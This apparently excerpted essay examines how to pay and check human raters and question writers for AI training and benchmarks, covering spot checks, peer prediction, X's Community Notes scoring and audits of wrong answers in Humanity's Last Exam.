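Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method. A trusted evaluator checks a random share of each person's work. The reward for each checked item depends on the evaluator's check, and every other item earns a fixed amount. Other raters no longer affect anyone's reward, so nobody gains by copying them.

The share that needs checking depends on the size of the bonus and the effort that careful work takes:

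p = c / (b × (h − l))

Here p is the share of items checked, c is what the extra effort costs the rater per item, and b is the bonus for matching the trusted evaluator. The chance of a match is h with high effort and l with low effort. If the extra effort costs the equivalent of 12 cents an item, the bonus is $2, and the effort raises the chance of a match from 50% to 80%, then p = 0.12 / (2 × 0.3) = 20%.

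Gao and colleagues showed that, under the existing rules, adding peer prediction on the other 80% of items increases the number of checks needed or at best leaves it unchanged, even though those reports contain information too. Suppose each peer-prediction point is worth $1 and everyone else is choosing the longer reply. A rater who starts judging honestly loses an average of 50 cents on every unchecked item, on top of the 12 cents of effort. To make honest judging worthwhile, the developer would have to check about 56% of items instead of 20%.

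Xu and colleagues dispute the general conclusion. They point out that Gao and colleagues held the bonus fixed, although a developer could double it and check half as often. They also consider paying raters by rank. In one of their simulations, ranking raters by how often they agreed with others motivated them more cheaply than checking 60% of their work.

However, the simulated raters reported whatever they saw, so they couldn't all choose "A" or the longer reply. This may be why plain agreement did so well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that easy signals remain a serious problem for people rating AI replies. They mention a proposal by Kong and Schoenebeck that would pay careful raters for predicting what careless ones will say. A rater could then earn money by predicting that most people will like the longer reply, and still report that the shorter one is correct.

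Spot checks have the best practical record of these methods, but that record comes from a classroom. Gao and colleagues report that two of them, working with others, used such a system over three years of a large course, with teaching assistants as the trusted evaluators, and that it worked well. Checking an essay takes a teaching assistant some time, but checking a proof or a medical recommendation may cost more than everything the raters earn.

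### Higher pay and chatbots

According to the formula, a developer could make fewer checks by paying larger bonuses, but the formula assumes that people respond only to money and effort. Xu and colleagues cite research from Amazon that found money to be the main motive of workers on its Mechanical Turk site, so the prediction may be more accurate for paid raters than for Stack Overflow's volunteers. The experiment by Liu and colleagues can't test this prediction, because everyone was offered the same pay.

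Two of the main studies of Google Answers found that a higher price didn't improve the answers. If raters respond similarly, a higher fee for each item may bring in more of them without making them more careful, unless the fee depends on the quality of their work. Payment should be less likely to crowd out other motives in people who would never have done the work unpaid. Crowding out could matter more if a company started paying some of Arena's voters or the volunteers on a project like OpenAssistant, who gave their time for other reasons. These predictions are all inferred from research on forums.

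More money can also attract cheats. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a site for AI training work, and complained that people "tried to cheat and scam the system". One person's impression doesn't show how common cheating is.

Chatbots make cheating much easier and weaken each of the rewards described so far. Raters who copy the same chatbot will agree with one another almost perfectly, so peer prediction could reward them as much as raters who all judge by length. Hidden tests with clear answers wouldn't stop this copying either.

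Spot checks become more expensive as chatbots improve. In the earlier example, a careless rater matched the trusted evaluator half the time. If a careless rater can now match 75% of the time by copying a chatbot, careful work raises the chance of a match by only 5 percentage points. With a $2 bonus, careful work wouldn't pay even if the developer checked every item. The developer would have to raise the bonus to $12 to keep checking only 20% of items.

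When a chatbot is as accurate as a careful person, a developer can't tell from a rater's accuracy whether the rater did the work or copied the chatbot. This matters a great deal if the developer is paying raters to find the chatbot's mistakes, because raters who copy it will approve those mistakes, though it may not matter if the developer only wants correct labels. The developer could spot-check raters on items that chatbots tend to get wrong, but somebody would have to find those items first.

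### Earning the right to write

Some systems reward good judgement with responsibility instead of money. On the social network X, volunteers in the Community Notes program write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In 2022, the company began requiring new contributors to prove themselves as raters before they could write notes. A contributor's score rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status, "helpful" or "not helpful", and falls when it contradicts it. Contributors can start writing notes once their score reaches five.

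This resembles a privilege on Stack Overflow, except that contributors earn it by predicting a collective decision. It gives newcomers a reason to rate carefully, but also to keep unusual opinions to themselves. Suppose a newcomer thinks a popular note is wrong but sees only a 30% chance that it will end up as "not helpful". If a rating that matches the outcome adds one point and one that contradicts it takes one away, an honest rating lowers the newcomer's score by an average of 0.4 points (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4), while skipping the note leaves it unchanged. If many newcomers skip the note, it will seem less controversial than it is.

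The way X decides a note's status protects some kinds of disagreement. It doesn't simply count votes. In the basic version of the method, a statistical model predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The average is μ, and i_u measures how generous a rater generally is. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that the model works out from past ratings, and which often resembles a political one. What remains is i_n, the note's appeal after allowing for the side it favours. The note generally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear as helpful.

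If the average is 0.2 and two equally generous raters are at opposite ends of the scale, +1 and −1, a partisan note with i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5 has predicted ratings of 0.8 and −0.2. The note therefore fails even if most raters are on the side that likes it. A note with i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0.1 has predicted ratings of 0.75 and 0.55, and it passes.

A political minority can therefore block a note, which it could not do under a simple majority vote. The method does much less for a specialist whose objection isn't political. If a virologist spots an error that readers on both sides miss, the note may still pass, and the virologist's score falls.

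A developer could avoid this by giving AI raters harder or better-paid work when their ratings match a later verdict from specialists, rather than the crowd's. A rater who disagreed with the crowd and turned out to be right would then advance faster. But it is unclear how much the prospect of promotion would motivate raters. In Jiang's experiment, privileges seemed to have little to do with why upvoted programmers answered more, and they may not matter more to raters.

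### Prizes for difficult questions

Developers also pay experts to write questions that test the limits of AI. The writer may be one of very few people who know the answer, so mistakes are hard to catch.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023, dealt with this by tying question writers' bonuses to how other people answered. Writers earned more when other specialists in the field reached the same answer, and when capable people from other fields got it wrong despite searching the web. Those answering also earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to try.

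A writer with a wrong answer would usually lose the specialists' part of the bonus. The design has some of the weaknesses of any reward for agreement, since specialists may share a misconception, and a writer earns less for a sound question that nobody else can answer. But the specialists had to work out an answer themselves, which is a much stricter test than reading the writer's solution and finding it plausible.

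Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions from many fields, relied more on prizes. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered a total of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper. Human experts reviewed only questions that leading AI models had failed to answer correctly, and they didn't have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

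Accepting only questions where AI models fail to match the official answer can greatly increase the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer. If the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, 95 of those remain. If the models match none of the 50 wrong answers, all 50 of those questions remain too. The share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 34% (50 out of 145), even if every writer was honest. Later reviewers would have to find the errors, which is difficult to do in five minutes for the hardest questions.

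Economic theory offers limited help here. In *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, Ghosh and McAfee (2012) studied contests in which people decide whether to enter and how hard to work. They showed that charging every entrant a small fee and giving the money to the winner can improve the best entry. Such a fee might discourage careless submissions to a question-writing contest, but their model assumes that the organiser can rank the entries perfectly by quality. If reviewers can't recognise a wrong answer, the larger prize may go to whoever writes the most impressive-looking question.

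### How many answers were wrong

The research organisation FutureHouse later used human review and AI analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues gave lower figures. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three fields rose to 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to count against an answer, which is fairly close to FutureHouse's result.

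The choice of rule matters because experts make mistakes too. If two experts each wrongly reject 10% of correct answers, and do so independently, at least one of them will reject a correct answer 19% of the time, but both will do so only 1% of the time. Counting an answer as wrong whenever any expert objects therefore overstates the number of errors, while requiring several experts to object may miss errors that only one of them knows enough to see.

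*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger review. Experts who worked at or were hired by the Chinese company Alibaba went through all 2,500 questions with help from AI models.

| Result of the review | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as released | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% includes questions where only the explanation was corrected and questions the team treated as uncertain because it lacked the expertise to judge them, so it isn't the share of questions with wrong answers. The test scores allow a better estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 10 percentage points higher on the whole revised test, and 38 points higher on the questions where reviewers had changed the wording or the answer. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 10/38, or 26%, of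 the test. Most other models' results imply nearly the same share.

Even that figure includes questions with ambiguous wording and some on which experts could reasonably disagree. In one technique, a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. One question was how often the larger model would accept a word if the two models were identical. The question's writer answered slightly less than 100%, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who has run the test might still prefer the original.

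The AI models used in the review could also have influenced the corrections. They solved each question several times, which helped identify suspicious answers, and sometimes suggested fixes. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they leaned towards the models' answers, the models' scores would have risen even where the original answer was right. Alibaba also makes some of the models the team tested.

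After the release of Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI announced payments for finding major errors in it, with the first person to report each error getting the money. This gives specialists a reason to look for problems that five minutes of review would miss. The person who objects also has to make the case, so the organisers can examine a specific argument instead of rechecking 2,500 answers. But they still have to decide who is right, and a specialist has little reason to spend a day on an answer that will probably turn out to be correct. Organisers could address the second problem by planting a few known errors, which would also show what share of them people find.
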